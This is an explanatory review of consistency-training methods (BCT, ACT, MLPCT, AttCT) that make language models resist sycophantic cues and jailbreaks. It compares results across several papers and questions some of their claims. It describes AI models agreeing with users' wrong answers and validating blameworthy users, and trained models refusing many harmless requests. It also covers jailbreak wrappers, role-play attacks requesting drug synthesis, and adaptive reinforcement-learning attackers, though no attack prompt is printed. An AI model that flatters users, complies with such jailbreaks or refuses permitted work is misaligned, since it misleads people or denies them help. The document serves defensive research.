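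### Matching attention patterns

Each transformer layer has several attention heads running in parallel. At every position, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares these distributions on the clean and wrapped prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P log(P/M) over the tokens. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean prompt, but 0.5 and 0.5 on the wrapped one. The midpoint M is then 0.7 and 0.3, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions' KL divergences from M, is about 0.10. It reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when the two distributions give weight to entirely different tokens.

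Gautam and colleagues say they chose this measure because it is symmetric and bounded, and stays finite when one distribution gives no weight to a token that the other uses. They compared seven candidate losses over 5,000 training steps. The Jensen–Shannon loss had the smoothest curve, while a loss on the outputs of attention grew exponentially in the later layers. This comparison shows which loss is easiest to train with, but not which one reduces sycophancy the most.

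With the default settings, AttCT reduced the BRR of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU from 51.7 points to 0.5. Comparing only the last quarter of the layers brought it below 0.1, but the same change made MLPCT worse. Differences of less than a point are too small to rank the AttCT settings, but AttCT evidently doesn't need the early layers in its loss. Adapting all four attention matrices clearly helped MLPCT. With AttCT, it lowered the BRR on a separate set of biased prompts from 2.3 points to 1.4 but raised it on MMLU from 0.5 to 2.6. Gautam and colleagues suspect that this is variation between groups of runs.

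Early AttCT models wrote incoherent text, so Gautam and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the starting model's predictions on ordinary instruction data. They later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug. With the bug fixed, the penalty only interfered with training, and at its highest setting it left a BRR of 22.9 points on MMLU instead of 0.5. BCT is less sensitive to added instruction data, since Chua and colleagues could mix in large amounts with little loss of effect.

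### Whether internal matching is BCT in another form

If the activations on the wrapped prompt matched the clean ones perfectly, the model would give its clean answer, which is also what BCT trains for. The two losses might therefore push the weights in the same direction. To check this, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method and tracked both losses. The distance between activations rose during BCT, and the cross-entropy on the clean answers barely fell during ACT. They conclude that the two methods change the model in different ways.

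The rise during BCT is weaker evidence than it seems. The ACT loss compares activations on the wrapped prompt under the new weights with activations on the clean prompt under the starting weights. If Irpan and colleagues plotted that quantity, any general drift in the activations would raise it, even if the trained model processed the two prompts more similarly than before. The finding still shows that BCT can reduce sycophancy without returning the model to its original internal state.

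Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model with all four losses and two random seeds. Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the other two methods' losses, while training with BCT mainly reduced its own. The losses have different scales, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

BCT and ACT also lead to different styles of answer. Irpan and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to play a cocky internet expert and explain how to extract a drug ingredient. The model refused flatly after BCT, while after ACT it stayed in character but talked about the dangers and gave no instructions. They found that ACT generally led to more such evasions and to refusals that explained more, perhaps because BCT trains the model on specific wording.

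### Combining the methods

ACT trains on the prompt and BCT on the response, so the two can be combined. Irpan and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash to defend against jailbreaks, using the best settings they had found for each method separately. The attack success rate, averaged over two test sets, was 6.6% with both methods and 5.7% with BCT alone. The model answered about 75% of harmless requests in both cases. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT gradient dominated because the ACT weight was small, so it remains unclear whether a better balance would help.

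For each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B), Gautam and colleagues combined the two anti-sycophancy methods with the lowest BRR on MMLU. They either alternated between the two during training or applied one after the other, in both orders. The combinations rarely beat the better single method. On Qwen3 4B, for example, ACT alone brought the BRR to about zero, while the three combinations left it at 3.4 to 7.1 points.

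On Gemma and Llama, the single methods had already brought the BRR to within about 1.5 points of zero, which left almost no room for improvement. A set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic left more room, because the models still agreed with the user at least 74% of the time. On these questions, every combination did worse than the better of its two methods alone. Gautam and colleagues infer that the objectives interfere with each other.

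BCT never ranked in the top two, so none of these pairs included it, and none tested an internal loss combined with an output loss. Gautam and colleagues did combine MLPCT with BCT against prefilled answers, and the pair did as well as BCT alone. In their post, they leave the design of a joint loss as an open question.

### An abandoned explanation for jailbreaks

Before comparing the trained models, Gautam and colleagues tested a hypothesis they called wrapper leakage. Under this hypothesis, jailbreaks work because the tokens of the harmful request attend too much to the surrounding jailbreak text, which pushes the model to comply.

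They took 200 harmful requests, added several jailbreak wrappers, and kept the requests that each model refused when asked plainly. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the wrappers drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model then complied or refused, so the size of the shift did not predict the outcome.

Next, they sampled 100 answers to a single jailbroken prompt and trained linear classifiers to predict compliance from activations early in the answer. The classifiers worked well on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but less well on Mistral 7B. Since the prompt was the same each time, the activations could differ only because of the words the model had already sampled, so the classifiers may partly have detected that a refusal had begun.

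Removing the output of selected attention heads reduced compliance on new jailbreaks and left answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. Weakening or strengthening such heads had small, inconsistent effects. So some heads matter, but not in the simple way the hypothesis predicted. AttCT came from a similar intuition, but its measured results don't depend on this explanation being right.

### What changes inside the trained models

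Gautam and colleagues then compared Gemma 3 4B with its four trained versions on 300 MMLU questions, each with a wrong suggestion. For each method, they calculated the average change in activations from the original model to the trained one at the last token of the prompt. The cosine between two methods' average changes measures how similar their directions are.

At layer 13, the directions of ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average cosine with one another of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero. BCT's direction had a cosine near zero with the other three at this layer, and at layer 28 it pointed partly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.22 to −0.45 in the MLP output.

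Neither a model trained on ordinary instructions nor a random vector of the same length as the real changes shared the common direction, so the similarity is unlikely to come from fine-tuning in general. When Gautam and colleagues added the direction of one internal method to the original model, it also produced later changes like those of the other two methods. A linear formula could predict the three methods' changes in the MLP output from their changes in the attention output, but it did so poorly for the instruction-trained model. Gautam and colleagues call the common pattern a shared linear pathway through the residual stream.

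Another of their tests gives little evidence of a mechanism specific to consistency training. They added a method's direction at one layer, recorded how this changed the residual stream at a later layer, and then subtracted that change. The effect on the answer disappeared for all four methods, including BCT. But the residual stream carries everything from one layer to the next at a given position. Subtracting the change restores the original state there, so the effect should disappear for almost any direction.

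Gautam and colleagues selected questions on which the original model gave the user's wrong answer and the trained model gave the right one, so the original model scored 0% and the trained model 100%. Copying a single residual-stream activation at layer 26 from the ACT model into the original model raised the original model's score to 78%. Copying activations from early layers, or from the BCT model, had little effect.

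Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from a run that works into one that fails tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behavior, not whether they are necessary. The patch was also late in the network, at layer 26 of 34, and at the position where the model is about to answer. The activation there may already largely contain the chosen answer, so copying it could transfer the result of the correction without showing how the model reached it.

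The comparison with BCT has a more basic problem. In Gautam and colleagues' runs on Gemma 3 4B, BCT barely changed the BRR on MMLU, which went from 52.0 to 52.4 points, while ACT reduced it to 0.1. BCT's direction could therefore differ because the training failed to remove the bias, not because BCT removes it in another way. The same doubt applies to Gautam and colleagues' loss curves, but less to those of Irpan and colleagues, whose BCT runs did reduce sycophancy on this model.

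Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a complete causal mechanism or shown that the pattern holds for other model families and kinds of pressure. Qwen3 4B would be a better model for repeating the comparison, since BCT reduced its BRR on MMLU from 37.8 to 24.2 points in their experiments.

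## Measured effects on sycophancy

The simplest test of consistency training keeps the cue from the training prompts and changes the questions. If a model has learned to ignore "I think the answer is B" on science questions, it should also ignore that cue on law or history questions. Researchers have run this test on more than ten models, and the results range from almost complete removal of the cue's effect to no reduction.

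### GPT-3.5-Turbo and the self-training control

Chua and colleagues reported the first result in 2024. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 600 questions, 150 each from LogiQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, which cover logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday situations. None of the training questions came from these datasets. The user always suggested a wrong option, and the model reasoned step by step before answering. The original model picked that same option 12.5% of the time when the user didn't suggest it.

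| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Picked the suggested wrong option (%) | BRR (points) | Accuracy with the suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5 | 23 | 48.0 |
| After self-training (control) | 29.0 | 16 | 50.2 |
| After BCT | 15.6 | 3 | 59.0 |

BCT removed 86% of the cue's effect. The model's accuracy with a misleading suggestion came within three points of its accuracy with no suggestion.

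The control model was trained on its own answers to clean prompts, with no cues in the data, yet its BRR fell by about 7 points, a third of the fall under BCT. Practice with multiple-choice questions, the added instruction data or further training on the model's own writing could each explain that drop. The control had all three, so the other 13 points under BCT must come from pairing a clean answer with a wrapped prompt. The control doesn't show that the model's own answers are the best targets, and correct answers written by someone else might have worked as well on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

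Two reduced versions of the training came close to the full result. The model picked the suggested option 17.2% of the time when only 2% of the training mixture was BCT pairs, and 18.3% of the time when the wrapped prompts were paired only with direct answers. The test asked for step-by-step reasoning, so most of the resistance to this cue carried over from direct answers to reasoning.

The starting figure of 23 points probably overstates how sycophantic GPT-3.5-Turbo was in general. Chua and colleagues chose these four question sets because the model showed strong bias on them, which made any improvement easier to detect.

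### Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues took their training questions from the same sources as Chua and colleagues and tested on MMLU. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is accuracy on unmodified questions. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 percentage point.

| Model | Before training | DPO | ACT | BCT |
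|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the four Gemma models, BCT and ACT each raised the first number by 10 to 15 points. Gemma 2 27B went from 70.4% to 80.0% with BCT and to 82.4% with ACT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, by far the strongest of the five models, BCT added only about 3 points, and the change with ACT was within the margin of error.

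Gemini improved less, only partly because it had less room to improve. If it spreads its errors evenly, it would pick the suggested option about 3% of the time without a cue. With the cue, it picked that option 14% of the time, so the cue added about 11 points. BCT reduced this effect to about 7 points and ACT to about 9. For Gemma 2 27B, the same calculation gives about 22 points before training, 13 after BCT and 10 after ACT.

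By this estimate, 55% to 67% of the cue's effect remained after BCT on each of the five models, compared with 14% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The training questions were the same, so the gap must come from differences in the models or in how the two groups trained and tested them. For example, Irpan and colleagues updated only the attention weights and ran Gemini with its step-by-step thinking turned off.

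The paper reports that the two methods perform equally well on sycophancy. That is fair for Gemma but overstates ACT's results on Gemini, where ACT also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini's F1 score, which combines the sycophancy and MMLU results, was slightly lower after ACT (0.872) than before any training (0.881).

DPO, the least predictable method, made Gemini follow the user almost twice as often. Gemini's accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, so lost knowledge does not explain the change. One possible reason is that Gemini seldom followed the user before training. In most of its training pairs, the preferred and rejected responses would then have given the same answer, and DPO would have trained on incidental differences in wording.

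The "Before training" column shows results for the model before consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues call their control. They did not include a self-training run like the one Chua and colleagues used, so some of BCT's gain may come from extra fine-tuning alone. This is less of a concern for ACT because it never trains on answers.

### Why accuracy sometimes rose

BCT raised MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points on Gemma 2 27B, and ACT raised it by 1.9 points on Gemma 3 27B, although the training was meant to protect accuracy rather than improve it. ACT's gain is more surprising because ACT gives the model no information about which answers are right.

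Irpan and colleagues offer two guesses. Learning to ignore irrelevant text may focus the model's attention on the relevant text, which would make it better at reading questions. Or ACT may just prepare the model to answer multiple-choice questions, which would help on MMLU but perhaps not elsewhere. A self-training control would help separate these explanations for BCT. ACT would need a different control, because with two identical prompts its loss starts at zero and the model learns nothing. Adding a sentence that favors no option might work.

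The small gain in accuracy may also come from how Irpan and colleagues chose which runs to report. For each method, they tried several learning rates and reported the best run, ranked partly by accuracy. This favors runs with a small gain, whatever caused it.

The accuracy gains don't look general. ACT raised accuracy on Gemma 3 27B but lowered it by about as much on Gemma 2 2B and Gemini. When Gautam and colleagues applied ACT to Gemma 3 27B in 2026 with a different set-up, the model's MMLU accuracy was 73.8% both before and after.

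### Five open models

Gautam and colleagues trained five open models with small LoRA adapters, each for one pass over 4,000 sycophancy prompts, and averaged the BRR ratios over the models. Attention matching (AttCT) had a ratio of 0.019 on a held-out set of biased questions, so about 2% of the original effect remained. ACT had the lowest ratio, 0.03, on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion. MLPCT came third on both tests, at 0.19 and 0.10. BCT's ratios were much higher, at 0.78 and 0.95.

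The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the MMLU results, as BRR in points:

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

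A negative number means the model picked the suggested option less often with the cue than without it, though values this close to zero are probably noise. After ACT, the cue raised the rate of picking that option by less than 2 points on every model. AttCT did nearly as well on four of them but left an effect of 8.6 points on Qwen3 4B, which accounts for much of AttCT's higher average on MMLU. BCT reduced the effect on Qwen3 4B but increased it on Qwen3 8B, where the effect also rose on the held-out questions, from 30.9 to 33.1 points.

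The BCT column is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Irpan and colleagues, who trained two of the same models, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and found that BCT raised avoidance of wrong suggestions by about 12 points on each. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Gautam and colleagues ran their tuning experiments for MLPCT and AttCT at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is very low for LoRA adapters. If BCT ran at the same rate, it may have been undertrained. BCT worked very well in their persona-attack experiments, which used a peak rate about 70 times higher and three passes over the data.

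ACT's results also differed between the two papers, but in the opposite direction. Gautam and colleagues used it to bring Gemma 3 4B to a BRR of 0.1 points, but in Irpan and colleagues' experiments the model still picked the user's wrong option 26.7% of the time, well above the roughly 11% expected without a cue. The case for matching internal activations over matching text therefore rests on one paper's settings. A fair comparison would tune both methods on the same models, report BRR for each, and include larger models, because ACT achieved least on the strongest model in either paper.

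Some of BCT's weakness may also come from training on fixed answers rather than from matching the model's output. Han and colleagues' on-policy method also matches output, but it did better than BCT on 2,000 MMLU questions with suggested wrong answers.

### Opinion questions

Gautam and colleagues also tested their models on 999 questions from a collection, written largely by language models, that Anthropic published in 2022. In each, a user states a view and then asks the model to choose between positions. Chua and colleagues give an example in which the user believes governments should regulate language technology because people could misuse it, and the options are to agree, disagree or choose neither. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%.

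Before training, the five models scored between 88% and 94%. Gautam and colleagues list this test among the failures that resist every current method, and the averages mostly bear them out:

| Method | Average agreement with the user (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 90 |
| BCT | 78 |
| ACT | 80 |
| MLPCT | 84 |
| AttCT | 84 |

Gemma 3 27B is a large exception in their results. BCT took it from 91.7% to 46.2%, while the other four models stayed above 82%. Without Gemma 3 27B, BCT's average would be about 88%, the worst of the four methods' averages. The drop is odd because BCT barely reduced the same model's sycophancy on MMLU. It could be a real effect, or the model may have started to favor one option letter regardless of what the user said, which would also give a score near 50%. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

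Two differences may explain why training on exam questions helps so little here. The model usually has an answer to an exam question that it gives without the cue, so training only has to preserve that answer, but it may have no settled answer to a question about regulation. The cue also differs, because the user names an option in training, and the model can learn to disregard that sentence, whereas in the opinion test the user describes their beliefs and the model has to work out which option fits.

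A high score on this test may not mean that the model is flattering anyone. Chua and colleagues left the test out of their study because GPT-3.5-Turbo openly reasoned about what "the individual" believed and then chose the matching option. It seems to have read the question as asking for the user's position. That is arguably a misunderstanding, which training a model to resist pressure wouldn't necessarily correct. A better test would state whose opinion the question asks for.

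### What multiple-choice tests miss

All the sycophancy scores above come from counting the option letters a model picks. Imran and colleagues also count letters, but they train with an argument for a wrong option as the cue and test on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Counting letters takes little effort and is objective, but it can't show whether a model praises a weak essay because the user wrote it, or tells someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

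*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, measures it with another test, ELEPHANT. The test contains 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum judged that all 2,000 posters were. GPT-4o grades replies to the open-ended requests, without a reference answer, on whether the model offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise without challenging it.

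These cases are also harder to turn into training pairs. "I think the answer is B" can be deleted from an exam question without changing what is asked, but a question about a quarrel with a sister depends on the user's account of it. ELEPHANT includes 1,591 pairs of prompts that describe the same dispute from opposite sides, and a model that tells both parties they are blameless is plainly inconsistent. However, neither prompt can serve as the plain version, so BCT and ACT would have no obvious target to train towards.

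Another gap is length, since a single suggestion is mild pressure compared with what a persistent user can apply. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only MMLU questions that a model answered correctly even after the options changed places, so its correct answers were clearly not guesses. On all three models tested, opinions repeated over several rounds overturned more of these answers than one opinion did. A model that resists a single suggestion may therefore still change its answer when the pressure is repeated.

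*SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to as many as 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply, so a model can't pass by learning a fixed script. *FIGS* (2026) objects that few real users would cross-examine a model almost continuously. It applies pressure within more ordinary conversations and scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy. Separate scores would be especially useful for testing consistency training, because a model trained to answer an upset user exactly as it answers a neutral one might stop agreeing with false claims and also stop being kind. Both changes would register as progress on a single sycophancy score.

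## Measured effects on jailbreaks and on harmless requests

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is of little use unless the model still answers harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in one test set, but the trained model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in another.

### The 2025 test

Irpan and colleagues measured ASR on harmful requests from ClearHarm and on WildguardTest, which includes human-labeled jailbreak attempts. They applied jailbreaks, some from training and some new, to produce 1,068 ClearHarm prompts and 2,040 WildguardTest prompts. They measured over-refusal on the 86 XSTest and 105 WildJailbreak requests.

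The researchers checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by labeling 80 responses to harmful requests and 104 to harmless ones by hand. They chose prompts on which the judge had rated the responses of two trained models differently, even though the models had similar overall scores. Their labels matched the judge's on 91% of the harmful cases and 79% of the harmless ones. Random labels would agree half the time, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.91 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.82 for harmful requests and 0.58 for harmless ones. These cases were deliberately hard, and the judge is presumably more accurate on ordinary responses. The over-refusal results are less certain than the jailbreak results because the judge was less reliable on harmless requests and far fewer prompts were used.

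As with sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues report the best of several runs for each method. They ranked the runs by the harmonic mean of safety on HarmBench and helpfulness on OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. The results below are percentages for two of their five models, with Gemini's thinking turned off.

| Model | Method | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
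|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No training | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No training | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
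| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT protected both models far better than ACT did. The 95% intervals on the attack success rates are about ±3 points or less, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise.

On all five models, BCT removed a larger share of the successful attacks on ClearHarm than on WildguardTest. On Gemini, it removed 96% on ClearHarm and 82% on WildguardTest, and on Gemma 2 2B it removed 96% and 57%. One possible reason is that fewer WildguardTest prompts resemble the jailbreaks in the training data. Another is that some WildguardTest requests may be less clearly harmful. BCT trained only on requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, so it does little to teach the model to refuse requests it would answer when asked plainly.

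ACT's results depended heavily on the model. On Gemma 2 27B it reduced ClearHarm ASR from 71.3% to 13.5%, a much larger fall than on Gemma 3 27B, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. The reason for this difference between models is unclear.

### Why BCT made Gemini refuse too much

After BCT, Gemini answered 73.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.1%, a drop far outside the margin of error. On the same requests, the four Gemma models' answer rates fell by 3 to 8 points.

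Some of Gemini's loss of helpfulness comes from how Irpan and colleagues selected the run, which was by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness. A setting that left an ASR of 20% and answered 88% of harmless requests would score about 0.84, as would one that left an ASR of 5% and answered 75%. A company whose users rarely attempt jailbreaks might well prefer the first. Irpan and colleagues report that some other BCT settings on Gemini gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness.

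The training data probably contributed too. Its targets were all refusals, so the model could lower its loss by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alikes with normal answers would fix this, but they did not test it. The data does affect the balance, since Gemini answered more of the harmless requests after training on an older model's refusals.

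*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* provides some related evidence. In those experiments, the training data included ordinary instructions with the same prompt on both the clean and the wrapped side. The total loss was

L = L(harmful pairs) + λ · L(ordinary pairs),

where λ sets the weight of the ordinary instructions. For an ordinary pair, the BCT loss rewards the model for answering as it did before training, and the ACT loss rewards it for keeping its activations unchanged. The added term recovered lost performance, especially for BCT. However, ordinary instructions don't look harmful, so this doesn't show that the same approach would stop a model from refusing look-alikes.

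How much the extra refusals matter depends on how often users send such requests. If 1% of ordinary requests resembled the WildJailbreak set, a 25-point drop would mean one extra wrong refusal per 400 requests. The share could be much higher for a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about crime.

### Whether ACT is free of this cost

Irpan and colleagues write in their post about the work that ACT had "virtually no negative impact on benign refusals". That holds for the four Gemma models, where no score on either set of harmless requests fell by more than 2 points after ACT, and several rose slightly.

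The effect is less clear for Gemini. After ACT, the share of XSTest requests that it answered fell from 89.5% to 81.4%, or seven more refusals on 86 prompts. The 95% intervals (82.6% to 95.3% before, 73.3% to 89.5% after) overlap, and judge errors on borderline responses could account for several of the seven. But overlapping intervals don't rule out an effect. Both versions of the model received the same prompts, so counting the prompts on which the verdict changed would be a more sensitive test. BCT led to only three more XSTest refusals than ACT did, and it stopped far more attacks.

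Irpan and colleagues conjecture that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with high precision and low recall, meaning that most of the prompts the model flags are harmful but it misses many harmful ones. After ACT, Gemini resisted 48% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks and refused 5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. After BCT, it resisted 97% and refused 27%.

That pattern fits the conjecture, but it also fits a single detector with two thresholds. A model that refuses only when nearly certain will miss many attacks and seldom refuse harmless requests. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing ACT with a milder BCT run that has the same ASR. The increases in helpfulness that suggested the idea are also tiny. On Gemma 3 27B, the rise from 97.1% to 100% on WildJailbreak is a difference of three prompts.

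*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* also examines what ACT changes in Qwen3 8B. The researchers averaged the difference that ACT made to the activations just before the answer begins, scaled it to a standard length, and added multiples of it to the untrained model's activations. With multipliers up to 5, the untrained model refused more jailbreaks than before and almost no harmless prompts. With a multiplier of 10, it refused almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. This supports the idea that ACT learns something fairly selective, though the selectivity falls as the push towards refusal gets stronger, as expected if refusal depends on a threshold.

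### Direct refusals and evasions

ASR counts a flat refusal the same as a reply that plays along with the prompt but provides no harmful information. Gemini gave both kinds of reply after both methods, though it gave the evasive kind more often after ACT. The open refusals differed too. In one of Irpan and colleagues' examples, a role-play prompt asks the model to act as an amoral chatbot and explain how to make a synthetic opioid. The BCT model declined in four sentences. The ACT model also declined openly, but it described the legal and physical dangers and gave a helpline number.

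Irpan and colleagues give selected transcripts but no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. ACT's ASR may also be less accurate than BCT's, because an evasive reply that discusses a dangerous subject in character is harder to grade than a flat refusal. They do not break down the 91% agreement with the judge by method, so readers cannot check this.

### A different ranking on five open models

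In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam and colleagues got a very different result in 2026. They took harmful requests from WildJailbreak and applied the same filter as Irpan and colleagues, keeping only those where a jailbreak overturned a refusal. This left between 65 and 175 of 400 requests, depending on the model. They trained LoRA adapters for 500 steps and tested on 100 prompts from each of three sources. On ClearHarm, the ASR in percent was:

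| Model | Before training | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

With 100 prompts, an ASR near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so most of the changes after BCT and MLPCT could be due to chance. AttCT roughly halved the ASR of both Gemma models, which is well beyond chance, but it made Qwen3 4B much easier to jailbreak. Averaged over the five models, AttCT reduced ASR from 35% to 27% on ClearHarm and from 23% to 16% on a second source, JBB. On held-out WildJailbreak requests, the average rose from 23% to 25%.

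AttCT brought the five models' ASRs closer together. On ClearHarm, they ranged from 6% to 51% before training and from 23% to 31% afterwards. On the WildJailbreak requests, the range narrowed from 5–32% to 21–27%. If AttCT had taught the models to ignore jailbreaks, the ASR of Qwen3 4B, which was already cautious, should have stayed about the same. AttCT may instead have changed how readily the models comply in general. Testing harmless requests would have helped to check this, but Gautam and colleagues did not do so.

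It is unclear how ACT compares with the other methods. Gautam and colleagues say in their main text that AttCT achieved the largest gains but was within error bars of ACT. However, they say in a note to their detailed results that they did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks, and in a summary table they give ACT exactly the same jailbreak figures as BCT. They therefore show no data to support the claim that ACT performed about as well as AttCT.

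BCT's results are harder to explain. It barely changed the average ASR in these experiments, but in Irpan and colleagues' 2025 experiments it reduced ASR on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%. Irpan and colleagues used more training examples, updated the attention weights directly instead of through small adapters, and chose the best of several learning rates. The two papers also used different jailbreaks and training requests. As with sycophancy, BCT may have been undertrained in the newer experiments, although Gautam and colleagues' jailbreak training with BCT did reduce sycophancy on Gemma 3 27B.

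The newer results are consistent with the earlier finding that BCT can work, but they suggest that it needs enough data or a strong enough update. They also suggest that AttCT is worth testing under the conditions in which BCT did well. MLPCT also matches internal states but did no better than BCT, so the results don't show that internal matching is better in general.

Gautam and colleagues checked for damage with three tests of arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. On the Llama and Qwen models, average accuracy after jailbreak training stayed within about 1.3 points of its starting value. On both Gemma models, the average was the same to three decimal places before training and after each of the four methods. That is surprising given how much AttCT changed the Gemma models' responses to jailbreaks, and may mean that the trained adapters were inactive during the tests.

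### Attackers that adapt to the defense

All the jailbreak results above come from fixed collections of prompts. Some of the jailbreaks in the 2025 test were new to the model, but Irpan and colleagues report a single score for familiar and new ones, so the 2.9% figure on Gemini doesn't show how well BCT handles a new attack. More importantly, nobody adjusted the attacks after seeing how the trained model responded, as real attackers can.

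Han and colleagues tested BCT against an attacker that adapts. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to rewrite harmful requests, rewarding it when the defended model complied. They compared BCT with on-policy consistency training (OPCT), in which the model trains on its own current answers. They used 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing.

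BCT and OPCT performed almost equally on fixed jailbreaks. Training reduced the ASR on the three models from between 32% and 38% to at most 4% with BCT and at most 1% with OPCT. The adaptive attacker succeeded against the untrained models about 97% of the time. After BCT, it succeeded on roughly 12% of requests against Qwen3 4B and 4% against Qwen3 8B, compared with 0% and 1% after OPCT. Han and colleagues state in their abstract that BCT blocked 87% of adaptive attacks on average, but their results section gives an average ASR of 5%, which would mean that it blocked 95%. The 87% figure is close to the result for Qwen3 4B alone.

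BCT and OPCT protected the third model, GPT OSS 20B, about equally well, but BCT also made it refuse far more harmless requests. After BCT, the model's accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following fell to single digits, so a low ASR is weak evidence that it learned to recognize jailbreaks. OPCT preserved much more of the model's ability.

ACT performed better than BCT against adaptive attackers in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, which covers five models that reason before answering. Both methods used the same training data, about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 ordinary instructions per model. Against fixed jailbreaks, ACT reduced the attack success rate to 4% or less on four of the five models, and BCT reduced it to 0% on two. The adaptive attacker succeeded nearly every time before this training. After ACT,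 its success rate was close to zero on three models, while BCT's protection was much less reliable. The two methods did about equally well on GPT OSS 20B.

This reverses the 2025 ranking, which may be partly because these models reason before they answer. BCT trains on every token of a long chain of thought as well as the answer, and 100 examples may not be enough to learn a robust refusal from so much text. ACT's loss covers only the tokens that the clean and wrapped prompts share at the end, about six in these experiments, however long the reasoning is. Because the jailbreaks reworded the whole request, those tokens were only the markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply. ACT therefore had to change the model's internal state at the point where the model starts to reason.

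ACT's MMLU scores were a few points below BCT's. The comparison includes no test on harmless requests that look harmful, where Irpan and colleagues found BCT's largest side effects, so the new ranking reflects protection against jailbreaks but not the full side effects.

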